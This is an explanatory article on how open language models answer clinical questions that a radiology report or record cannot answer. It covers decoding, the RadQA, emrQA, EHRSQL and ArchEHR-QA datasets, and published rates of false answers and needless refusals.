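# Hallucination in open decoder language models asked clinical questions that their context cannot answer

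## Clinical records, open language models and the questions put to them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Hospitals and researchers use language models to answer questions about a patient from a document in their record, such as a radiology report or a discharge summary. When the document does not contain the answer, the right response is a brief statement that the information is missing, but language models often produce an answer anyway. Researchers treat this as a form of hallucination, which is generated text that its source does not support. The problem matters particularly for open models because hospitals can download their weights (the numbers set by training) and run them inside their own networks, as anyone can.

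A constructed case shows what can go wrong. A doctor gives a model this ultrasound report and tells it to answer from the report alone:

> Renal ultrasound. Right kidney 10.8 cm, left kidney 11.1 cm. No hydronephrosis. No stones. Simple cyst, 1.4 cm, upper pole of left kidney. Impression: simple left renal cyst.

Suppose a user gives a model the report of an ultrasound scan and asks for the patient's creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure in the blood to judge how well the kidneys filter. An ultrasound scan cannot measure creatinine. The hospital's laboratory system may hold the value, but the question is unanswerable because the value is not in the context, which is the text that the model receives with the question.

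One possible response is "The report contains no creatinine value", after which the model stops. This is a clean abstention. Another is "The creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, within the normal range", which is an invented answer because that number appears nowhere in the report. A third response begins with the same correct sentence as the abstention but goes on to explain what creatinine is, recommend a repeat scan of the cyst in six months and list the kidney lengths. The fourth repeats the correct sentence until the software cuts it off. In the third and fourth responses, the model correctly declined to answer but still produced something a clinician could not use. Text that loops, drifts off the question or runs past its proper end is called degenerate output. In this setting, researchers have studied it much less than the decision to answer.

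### How a decoder model writes a response

Almost all current chat models are decoder models: they write one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

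*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or the hospital controls. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens.

The two basic ways to pick a token are greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that the response so far reads "The creatinine is", and that at *T* = 1 the model assigns 0.6 to the digit "1", 0.3 to "not" and 0.1 to "normal" (the figures are made up). Three times in ten, sampling would pick "not", which could continue as "not in the report". At *T* = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Greedy decoding would pick "1" every time.

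Researchers favour greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, used temperature 0 for 11 of the 13 models they tested. But this setting does not prevent false answers, meaning any answers to unanswerable questions. When a false answer is the most likely continuation, greedy decoding reliably produces it.

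A response normally ends when the model emits its end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary item that makes the software stop. At every step, the model scores this token against all the others. If "Creatinine" outscores it after "The report contains no creatinine value.", the model begins a second sentence and from then on conditions on that sentence too. It cannot go back and delete text. In the looping response, the most likely token after the full stop is the first word of the same sentence, and each repetition tends to make another more likely. A response that doesn't end with the end-of-sequence token stops at an output limit set by the operator. Sinha and McDonald set theirs at 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for several hundred copies of a short refusal.

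A model receives one continuous string of tokens. The chat template is the fixed pattern that divides this string into the operator's instructions, the user's message and the place where the response should begin. It also sets the marker that ends a response, which is usually also the end-of-sequence token. The provider of a hosted service handles this, but a hospital that runs the weights itself has to apply the right template and configure the right stopping token. The template does not prevent the model from using what it learned outside the report. The instruction to use only the report is more text in the same string, and it works only as far as training has made the model follow it.

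That training comes in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model assigns high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The model gains parametric knowledge, which is whatever it absorbed from that text, and a tendency to continue documents plausibly. A pretrained model that receives the ultrasound report and the question might continue with a number or with another question. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. The weights are updated in much the same way, but the examples teach the model to respond to questions and to stop when the response is complete. The model can also learn to abstain at this stage if the developers include examples of abstention. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those that score well more likely.

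Medical versions usually start from a general model and repeat some of these stages with medical material. For MedGemma's text training, Google used a larger instruction-tuned model's responses to several medical question sets and about 200,000 synthetic questions. Most of those sets consist of exam questions or health questions from the public, which a model answers from parametric knowledge. Google also trained the 27-billion-parameter version on questions about synthetic patient records, which is much closer to the doctor's task in the constructed case.

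### Models that mark an answer instead of writing one

Older clinical systems worked differently. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder: it reads the whole input at once, in both directions, and produces a numerical representation of each token without writing any text. For question answering, developers add a small layer that scores every token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. The score of a span is the sum of its start and end scores. "No answer" has a score of its own, which the system computes at a special position at the front of the input, and the system returns the best span only if

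best span score > no-answer score + τ,

where τ is a threshold that developers tune on held-out questions. Raising τ makes the system abstain more.

Given the ultrasound report, such a system could still wrongly mark "1.4 cm" as the creatinine. It could not produce "1.1 mg/dL", because that text is not in the report, and it could not ramble or loop. T5, which Google introduced in 2019, is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the input and its decoder writes the output token by token, so it can invent or repeat text, although developers have often fine-tuned T5 models for a single task with short outputs.

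Scores for all three designs exist on RadQA, a set of physicians' questions about radiology reports in which a quarter of the test questions have no answer. The usual measure, F1, gives 1 for a correct abstention, 0 for a wrong decision about whether to answer, and otherwise a mark for word overlap with the reference answer. Sinha and McDonald list a published BERT system at 0.636 and a fine-tuned T5 variant with 3 billion parameters at 0.775. Their own 13 decoder models, with no example questions in the prompt, scored between 0.588 and 0.748, and the best of the seven open ones scored 0.710. These scores can't be used to rank the architectures, because the BERT and T5 systems had trained on the task, the decoder models had not, and the published scores were calculated slightly differently. They do show that a small specialised model can still compete on this task with general models many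 times its size.

A decoder model can also be made to give its output in the form an encoder would. Sinha and McDonald required each model to return the exact words of the answer, a yes-or-no flag for answerability and a short rationale in a fixed format. The flag lets the model abstain explicitly and makes its decisions easy to count. But the fixed format leaves little room for a rambling refusal, so such a test shows almost nothing about how the same models decline in free text.

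### Why hospitals run open models, and which ones

Hospitals use open language models mainly for privacy. The best-known closed models run on their owners' servers, so using them means sending patient text out of the hospital. Hospitals in many countries do not permit that, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026), which describes a local system at University Hospital Bonn. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan processes patient data inside a closed network, and staff there cannot call an outside model at all, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026). Running a model locally is not enough to make it secure, because chat histories and server logs become a new store of sensitive data that the hospital has to protect (Nowak, Laß and colleagues,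 2026).

A hospital that makes light use of a language model might save nothing by running it on its own server. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, estimates that a mid-sized hospital would pay $900,000 a year at the cloud prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or $150,000 once for a server that could handle the same load. The estimate leaves out electricity and staff, and it assumes 15 requests a second (54,000 an hour) for twelve hours a day. The 22 radiologists in the Bonn pilot sent 40 requests in their busiest hour.

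Local weights also stay the same until the hospital changes them. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) lists this as an advantage, along with privacy and the absence of per-query fees, and contrasts it with hosted models that change without notice or disappear when the vendor retires them. For unanswerable questions, this seems to me a serious advantage even apart from cost, because a hospital's measurement of how often its model gives false answers holds only for the version it tested.

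"Open" here means little more than that the weights are available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders therefore usually cannot check how many examples of abstention a model was trained on.

The strongest open model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it about three months behind the best closed models on a general index, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, about six months behind. Hospitals tend to run older or smaller models. Since September 2026, the Hokkaido system has used Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, on a single server with eight high-end graphics processors. The Bonn team ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1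 in its pilot and names OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as lighter alternatives.

Few clinics have such hardware. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) gives dental schools as an example of places where large models may be out of reach. In *The Clinical Fingerprint*, Ayadi (2026) calls models under 10 billion parameters the practical standard for private medical AI. That is an overstatement, given Bonn and Hokkaido, but models of that size are roughly what a single ordinary graphics card can run.

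The newest medical model is MedGemma 2, which Google announced on December 3 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). Google trained it to parse both health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). It comes in a 26B version for hospital servers and a smaller one for phones and offline workstations (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). Another family, HuatuoGPT-o1, includes versions built on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to the patient-safety benchmark *PSEBench* (2026).

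Research on these systems lags well behind model releases. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 medical papers and found that by the second quarter of 2026 the newest model a paper named was, on average, about 18 months old at publication. Purpose-built medical models made up at most 2.6% of model mentions in any quarter. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation from August 2026, shows a similar lag, as its newest open model dates from May 2025. Error rates in this literature therefore mostly describe general models that are one or two generations old, and a current model may do better or worse.

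### Unsupported is different from untrue

For questions about a record, hallucination means text that the supplied context does not support, whether or not the text is true. If the laboratory did measure the patient's creatinine at 1.1 mg/dL, the invented answer is correct but still a hallucination, because the model had no way of knowing the value and would have written the same for a patient in kidney failure. Similarly, the remark that simple cysts are usually harmless is medically sound but does not appear in the report. Conversely, if the radiologist typed "left" for "right", a model that repeats the error is faithful to the report but misinforms the doctor.

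*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more widely, as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". That definition suits general medical advice, where there may be no record to check the answer against. It is less useful here because a lucky guess about a patient might not count as misleading.

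In the Hokkaido tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, but its medical knowledge was not enough to answer most questions about the documents the hospital keeps for its staff, such as manuals, fee schedules and guidelines. It answered 10.7% of 180 such questions correctly without the documents and 97.2% when it could search and read them. Enda and colleagues also put either the full text of an attachment into the context or none of it, so that the model does not answer as if it had read a whole document after seeing only part.

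How much inference "support" allows is harder to settle. "No hydronephrosis" does not literally state that the kidneys are free of swelling from backed-up urine, but any clinician would infer it. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice. They had a language model write clinical notes from 100 transcripts of consultations and had a second model judge each claim in the notes. When the judge accepted only what the transcript explicitly stated, it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. When it also accepted paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, the average fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The similar averages do not prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. But changing the rule alone changed the rate nearly fourfold, so readers have good reason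 to check which rule was used for any published hallucination rate.

Even under the lenient rule, a specific drug, dose or test with no basis in the transcript always counted as hallucination. A creatinine value surely belongs with these, since clinical reasoning cannot derive one from an ultrasound report. An answer can also be false when its words appear in the source. If a model replied "The creatinine is 1.4", it would have copied the number from the report, where 1.4 is the width of a cyst in centimetres. A check that only looked for the number in the text would pass this false answer.

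## What makes a clinical question unanswerable from its context

Whether a clinical question is answerable depends on the question, the supplied context, and a standard of support, which is the rule for how directly the context must back an answer. A question is answerable if the context supports at least one answer under that standard. The creatinine question from the constructed case, for example, could be answerable if the context were a page of laboratory results. Loosening the standard can make more questions answerable, never fewer. Adding context usually makes more answerable too, unless the new text contradicts the old.

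*RadQA* (Soni and Roberts, 2022), a dataset of physicians' radiology questions, includes a question that can be answered from one section of a report but not from another. The question is "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?", which asks whether the heart's outline on a chest X-ray has grown. The Findings section, which describes the images in detail, describes the heart as "enlarged in size", so the annotators marked those words as the answer. The Impression, which summarises the findings, mentions only fluid in the lungs from heart failure and fluid around them, so for that section the label is "Not answerable". Heart failure suggests that the heart may be large but doesn't establish it, because hearts can fail without enlarging.

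### Kinds of unanswerable question

The creatinine question is the simplest kind, because the report never mentions the topic. Nothing in the text resembles an answer.

An unanswerable question is harder to recognize when it is a near miss, meaning that the context covers something close to what the user asked and so contains the words for a wrong answer. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a question about fluid in the interstitial spaces, the supporting tissue inside the lungs. The report mentioned pleural fluid, which collects outside the lungs. One annotator marked the pleural fluid as the answer, while the other marked the question unanswerable, which became the final label. Both annotators were physicians, so near misses can mislead experts too.

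Sinha and McDonald include another near miss in some of their prompts as an example of a question the model should decline. The question is about gallbladder stones, but the report describes a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. They explain to the model that the report does not mention the information. A clinician could object that the answer is "no", because a patient without a gallbladder has no gallbladder stones.

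Some questions assume something that the context denies. The constructed report rules out stones, so "How large is the stone in the right kidney?" has a false premise. A useful response corrects the premise. "The report does not say" would be a poor response, because the report establishes that there is no stone. The RadQA annotators treated one such question as answerable. It asked whether a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) had pushed the structures in the middle of the chest aside, and they marked "No pneumothorax" as the answer. If that report had never mentioned a pneumothorax, the question would have been unanswerable.

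A context can also mention the subject of a question but omit the detail needed to answer it. A discharge summary might tell the patient to continue furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, without giving a dose. The constructed ultrasound report has no date and no comparison with an earlier scan, so it cannot show whether the cyst has grown. Models are prone to inventing missing details because the form of the answer is so predictable. Furosemide tablets come in only a few common strengths, so a model that guessed one would often be right by luck.

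The last kind is a question that can be answered from general medical knowledge but not from the report, such as "Do simple kidney cysts need treatment?" If the doctor has told the model to answer from the report alone, the model should decline, or at least make clear that its answer comes from outside the report.

That instruction cannot mean that the model should use no medical knowledge. Soni and colleagues examined 100 answerable RadQA questions and judged that 73 needed medical or other outside knowledge to connect the question with its answer. When a question asked about infiltrates in the lung, for example, the annotators marked "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities" as the answer, because infiltrates show up on an X-ray as opacities. The record contains that fact and a reader needs medical knowledge only to recognise it, whereas in the cyst question the fact itself would have to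 come from outside knowledge. Some questions fall in between, such as "Is the right kidney a normal length?", which requires the 10.8 cm from the report and a normal range from somewhere else.

### "There is none" and "the report does not say"

"No hydronephrosis" is an answer, because it means the radiologist looked for hydronephrosis and found none. Such negative answers are common. Of the 100 answerable questions that Soni and colleagues examined, 23 had one. A model that declined to answer whenever it identified no positive finding would withhold all of these answers.

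The opposite mistake is to treat a report's silence as a negative finding. If a report never mentions the ureters, the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys to the bladder, then "There are no stones in the ureters" is a false answer. The error is easy to miss because the answer sounds like a careful reading of the report. Clinicians sometimes treat silence as evidence, with some reason, since a radiologist who saw a large mass would have written it down. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the scan could have shown the problem and whether the radiologist looked for it.

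A real report in Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, raises all of these issues at once. The patient had blood in the urine, and the radiologist examined the kidneys and bladder by ultrasound. The RadQA question is "Do we notice any stones in the kidneys, ureters or bladder?" It is really three questions, and the label for each depends on the standard:

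| Part of the question | Text in the report | If only explicit statements count | If reasonable inference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | No evidence of "renal calculi" (kidney stones) | No stones | No stones |
| Bladder | "normal in appearance" | Not stated | No stones |
| Ureters | None | Not stated | Not stated, or at most "no sign of a blockage" |

A reader can fairly infer that the bladder has no stone, because a radiologist would be unlikely to call a bladder normal after seeing a stone in it. The ureters are harder to judge. The report excludes hydronephrosis, which is some evidence against a stone that blocks a ureter but little evidence against a small stone that lets urine past, and ultrasound often misses stones in the ureters. The report therefore answers one of the question's three parts under the strict standard and two under the lenient one. It answers all three only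 if the reader assumes that any stone it doesn't mention is absent.

RadQA labels the question answerable, and its reference answer is the phrase that excludes hydronephrosis and renal calculi. That answer is correct for the kidneys but leaves out the bladder and ureters. A free-text answer could be more complete: "The report describes no kidney stones and a normal bladder. It does not mention the ureters." A system that must return either one passage from the report or "no answer" can't give that answer. The label also affects training. Al Nahian and Kavuluru use this case to illustrate how they build pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and the empty answer is among the rejected ones. A model trained on that pair would learn not to abstain here, although abstention is defensible under the strict standard.

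The annotators disagreed about how much inference to allow. One question asked whether a chest X-ray showed consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung). The report described patchy opacities at the bases of both lungs, which could be consolidation or have another cause, such as partial collapse of the lung. One annotator marked the opacities as the answer and the other marked the question unanswerable, and in this case they settled on the opacities.

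### RadQA: questions from people who had not seen the report

People who write questions while reading a document tend to ask ones it answers. To avoid this, Soni and colleagues showed two physicians only the referrals for 1,009 radiology reports on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. In a referral, the ordering doctor gives the patient's condition and the reason for the scan. The physicians wrote at least one question for each reason, then read the full report and marked the shortest sufficient answer in the Findings, the Impression, both or neither.

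Unanswerable questions therefore arise much as they would in a hospital, when someone wants to know something that the radiologist did not write about. The physicians imagined what the ordering doctor wanted, so these questions do not come from real use, but they are closer to it than questions that researchers design to have no answer.

A question marked unanswerable in RadQA often has its answer in the other section of the same report. RadQA counts each of its 3,074 questions twice, once for the Findings and once for the Impression, which makes 6,148 items. Of these, 1,754 (29%) are unanswerable. In the test set that Sinha and McDonald used, 154 of 614 items (25%) are unanswerable. They count 255 answerable items for the Findings and 205 for the Impression. If the test set consists of 307 questions that each appear twice, as the design implies, then 52 of the unanswerable items belong to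 the Findings and 102 to the Impression. Since only 52 questions have no answer in the Findings, at least 50 of the 102 must have one there. A model should decline these questions if it receives only the Impression but answer them if it receives the whole report.

The labels are usable but noisy. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators gave exactly the same answer for 50% of items. Many differences were only about where an answer begins or ends. But when Soni and colleagues reviewed 100 questions with a disagreement, they found 27 where one annotator had marked an answer and the other had marked none. If that sample is typical, the annotators initially disagreed about answerability on roughly 13% of all items, which is a lot when only 29% are unanswerable. The annotators later reconciled their labels, which presumably removed many of the errors.

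Sinha and McDonald warn that some questions may be mislabeled as answerable or unanswerable, and no radiologist adjudicated the labels for their study. If ten of the 154 test questions labeled unanswerable did have answers, a flawless model would appear to give false answers to 6.5% of them.

### emrQA: templates that always have an answer

Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) built *emrQA*, a much larger dataset of more than 400,000 question-answer pairs, by automating most of the work. They collected questions from physicians and other medical experts and reduced them to 680 templates, such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?" They then filled the templates from existing annotations of clinical notes, in which experts had marked drugs, doses, test results and so on for earlier research competitions. If an annotation linked nitroglycerin to 40 mg, the software could generate both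 the question and the answer.

This method produces no unanswerable questions. Where the annotations held no answer, as with "How much does the patient smoke?", Pampari and colleagues generated no question-answer pair. They could not have labelled such questions unanswerable, because a missing annotation does not prove that the note lacks the information. They suggest that future versions could include questions unrelated to the note. This would mostly add questions about topics the note never mentions, which are probably the easiest to recognise as unanswerable, and few about missing doses or near misses.

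Even the answers in emrQA vary in quality. For *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020), two experts checked 50 question-answer pairs from each of the dataset's two main parts. The answers about relations between problems, tests and treatments scored 4.75 out of 5, and 92% exactly matched what a human would have marked. The answers about medications scored 3.92, and only 26% matched. The medication notes break sentences across lines and emrQA takes whole lines as answers, so many of its answers are fragments. Yue and colleagues also found that 96% of the medication answers and all of the relation answers contained the key phrase of the question. A system can therefore do well by finding the drug's name and returning the line around it. If the question asks for a dose and the note names the drug without one, such a system would give a false answer.

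In the one direct test of what emrQA teaches, Soni and colleagues trained BERT on emrQA alone and tested it on RadQA. Oddly, it declined essentially every question. Its scores also suggest that RadQA's development set (the questions for tuning a system) and test set may have switched places between the original paper and the released files. A system that always declines scores exactly the share of questions that are unanswerable, and this one scored 25.08% on the development set and 35.21% on the test set. But 25.08% is 154 out of 614, the unanswerable share that Sinha and McDonald report for the test set. Al Nahian and Kavuluru's results fit this explanation, since their models did better on the test set than on the development set, while the original models trained on RadQA did worse on it. If the sets did switch, later papers have compared their systems with BERT scores from different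 questions.

### EHRSQL: questions that the database has no place for

The context can also be a database. In *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a South Korean university hospital what they would want to ask a voice assistant with access to the hospital's structured records, and received 1,742 questions from 222 people. The model's task is to translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database then returns the answer.

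Lee and colleagues turned the questions into 230 templates, 56 of them unanswerable, and removed ambiguous wording. Some templates are unanswerable because the database has no column for the information, such as a patient's next hospital visit or whether the patient signed a consent form. Others need outside knowledge, such as "What is the effect of {drug_name}?" The labels are more reliable than RadQA's because anyone can check whether a column exists.

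The drawback is a narrower definition of "unanswerable". The researchers kept an answerable question only if its query returned at least one result. The test would therefore exclude a question about a patient's creatinine if nobody had measured it, even though the record can't answer that question. This gap is fairly harmless in a database, because a correct query returns nothing and the software can report that, but a model that reads free text has to detect the missing value itself.

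The poll had told staff not to ask for outside knowledge or for the reasons behind clinical decisions, and the unanswerable questions came from people who did so anyway. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports that these questions lacked variety and that simple filters, based on short word sequences and on the model's own scores for its output, could catch most of them. Results on these questions could therefore make a system look better at abstaining than it is. For the 2024 competition, the organisers added questions written to mislead, including some about columns that do not exist. The new test set has 1,167 questions, of which 233 are unanswerable.

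### ArchEHR-QA: patients' questions with matching notes

Patients ask longer and messier questions than clinicians do. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes ArchEHR-QA, which pairs posts from a public health forum with hospital notes from MIMIC. The posts and notes come from different patients, so the researchers searched for notes that fitted each post and edited the post slightly where necessary, for example by changing a mother to a father. They kept a note only if it could help answer the question. The dataset has 134 cases and no set of unanswerable questions, so it cannot measure how often a model answers when it should decline.

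The dataset's annotators marked each sentence of a note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians who reviewed the 3,450 labels kept 77% of them, and a second reviewer then kept 85% of the revised labels. When reviewers changed a label, they most often downgraded a sentence from essential to supplementary. Agreement on which sentences matter was therefore reasonable, but these reviews did not measure agreement on whether the note answers the question at all.

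The clinicians' reference answers sometimes go beyond the notes. In one case, a relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair of a patient's aorta, the body's main artery. The note gives the reason, a ruptured aorta. The clinician adds that a patient with such a rupture will die without immediate repair, which is medical knowledge that isn't in the note. The clinician also argues that the surgery was clearly necessary because the patient's heart stopped twice during the operation, although events during an operation cannot be the reason for starting it. Part of the scoring compares a model's answer with the clinician's, so a model can score higher by adding the same unsupported remarks.

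## False answers and needless refusals as two separate errors

A model that answers questions from a report can make two opposite mistakes about whether to answer. It can give a false answer, which tells the doctor something the report does not support, such as an invented creatinine value. It can also decline a question that the report does answer, which is called an over-abstention and leaves the doctor to look in the full text. The usual score for RadQA combines both mistakes with the quality of the answers, so two models with nearly the same score can give very different numbers of false answers.

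### How F1 combines the errors

The score is F1, in the form that *SQuAD* (2016) introduced for a test of reading comprehension. Software compares the words in the model's answer with those in the reference answer and ignores word order, punctuation and articles. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference. Recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. Then

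F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a doctor asks how large the cyst in the constructed ultrasound report is. The reference answer is "1.4 cm" and the model returns "Simple cyst, 1.4 cm". Two of its four words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The answer is right, but the two extra words lower its score by a third. If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions.

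Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added unanswerable questions to the test in *Know What You Don't Know*. They scored a correct abstention as 1 and a wrong decision about whether to answer as 0, a rule that RadQA adopted. About half of their test questions had no answer, so a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 out of 100. The best system they trained scored 66.3.

RadQA's test set has 614 items, of which 154 are unanswerable. A system that always abstained would score 0.251. One that never abstained but quoted every available answer perfectly would score 0.749 (460/614), slightly more than the best of the 13 models that Sinha and McDonald tested, even though it would give a false answer to every unanswerable question.

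Two simple rates separate the errors:

- The false-answer rate (FAR) is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers.
- The over-abstention rate (OAR) is the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

Some papers report 1 − FAR instead of FAR. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists it as "abstention recall", the share of cases needing abstention in which the model abstains.

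The link between F1 and FAR on the RadQA test set is exact:

F1 = (sum of scores on answerable questions + 154(1 − FAR)) / 614

The sum on the right depends on OAR and on how well the model quotes the answers it gives. A model can therefore make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other while keeping the same F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and LLaMA 4 Maverick, an open one from Meta, are an example. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Sinha and McDonald report.

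| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LLaMA 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, out of 154 | 18 (FAR 0.117) | 35 (FAR 0.227) |
| Over-abstentions, out of 460 | 59 (OAR 0.128) | 28 (OAR 0.061) |
| Points from correct abstentions | 136 | 119 |
| Points from answers | about 304 | about 317 |
| F1 | 0.717 | 0.710 |

Maverick gave 17 more false answers than Sonnet and lost 17 points for them. It regained about 13 points by answering more of the answerable questions. The remaining 4 points, divided by 614 questions, account for the whole difference of 0.007 in F1. But the difference in FAR is 0.110, and Maverick's rate is nearly twice Sonnet's.

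A single score can include an explicit penalty for false answers. For the 2024 EHRSQL competition, Lee and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct query or a correct abstention, 0 for declining an answerable question, and −*c* for a wrong query or for any query in response to an unanswerable question. The value of *c* depends on how reliable the system has to be. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses the same score for newer systems. If RadQA's F1 also deducted 10 points for each false answer, Sonnet's lead over Maverick would grow from 0.007 to 0.28. But someone still has to choose *c*, and a reader who would have chosen a different value needs both error rates.

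### Thirteen models on RadQA

Sinha and McDonald's October 2026 study is the most direct measurement of both errors in open models. Without examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had an F1 between 0.669 and 0.738, while FAR ranged from 0.117 to 0.260 across all 13. The table gives the results for the open models. Its two right-hand columns show the rates when the prompt contained three worked examples, one of them with an unanswerable question.

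| Open model | F1, no examples | FAR, no examples | OAR, no examples | FAR, three examples | OAR, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.669 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.686 | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.130 | 0.224 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.156 | 0.109 |
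| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 0.260 | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 0.672 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.185 |

Without examples, the open models answered 20% of the unanswerable questions on average and the closed models 15%. FAR varied more among the open models than between the two averages. GPT-OSS 120B had a lower FAR than four of the six closed models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released almost a year later. DeepSeek V3.2 and LLaMA 4 Scout gave the most false answers, 40 each.

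GPT-OSS 120B's low FAR comes partly from a general tendency to decline questions, since only Ministral declined more of the answerable ones. But declining often does not guarantee a low FAR. Ministral declined a fifth of the answerable questions and still answered 18% of the unanswerable ones. Model size does not explain the ranking either. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had about the same FAR as GPT-OSS 20B.

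Most of these differences are too small to trust. The 154 unanswerable questions come from only 57 reports, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-OSS 120B runs from 7% to 20%. Sinha and McDonald compared every model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest FAR, and only Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Scout, all open models, were reliably worse. The order of the other models could easily change on another set of reports, and all of RadQA's reports come from one hospital. No radiologist checked the false answers, so the study cannot show how many would have misled a clinician.

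Models that read reports better did not clearly give fewer false answers, so developers may not be able to concentrate on reading alone. Across the 13 models, a higher F1 went with a lower FAR (a rank correlation of −0.59), but F1 includes correct abstentions, so some of that correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. When Sinha and McDonald scored only the answerable questions, the correlation weakened to −0.28, which could be chance. They also looked within each model at the 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions, and found that a model that quoted the answers in a report well was no less likely to give a false answer about the same report. With only about four answerable questions per report, this test could have missed a modest effect.

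False answers also account for only a small part of the F1 shortfall. They were 4.4% of all responses, over-abstentions were 8.7%, and the average model's F1 was 0.308 below a perfect score. False answers therefore account for about a seventh of the loss. Answers with the wrong boundaries, such as the one with two extra words about the cyst, account for much more. A developer could raise a model's F1 considerably without reducing false answers, the error that matters most here.

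### What one unanswerable example changes

Adding worked examples to the prompt is a common way to improve a model without training it. Sinha and McDonald added three, one at a time: a question with an answer in the Findings, one with an answer in the Impression, and the unanswerable question about gallbladder stones. Average F1 rose from 0.692 with no examples to 0.698 with one and 0.706 with two, then fell to 0.693 when they added the unanswerable question.

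To find out why, they split each change in F1 into two parts. Let *d* be the change in a question's score between two prompts. Then

change in F1 = (sum of *d* over answerable questions answered both times) / 614 + (sum of *d* over all other questions) / 614

They call the first part extraction because the model answered both times and only the quality of the quotation could differ. The second part, the answerability shift, includes every question the model answered one time but not the other.

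The unanswerable example lowered average F1 by 0.0126, with the answerability shift contributing −0.0127 and extraction +0.0001. The example changed how often the models answered but barely changed the quality of their answers. On unanswerable questions, it removed 73 false answers and added 18, a net reduction of 55 across the 13 models. On answerable questions, it removed 272 answers that the models had given without it.

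Withdrawing those answers did some harm, because three-quarters of them had scored at least 0.5. Their average score was 0.701, close to the 0.745 average of the answers that the models kept. The models had become more reluctant to answer in general, with no clear sign that they were selectively withdrawing weak answers.

The benefit was also uneven. Scout accounts for 34 of the 55 avoided false answers. Its FAR was 0.260 with no examples, rose to 0.403 when the prompt contained one answerable example, and fell to 0.123 after the unanswerable one. Scout seems to have copied the behavior shown in the examples. Only 7 of the 13 models gave fewer false answers after the last example, while 12 declined more of the answerable questions.

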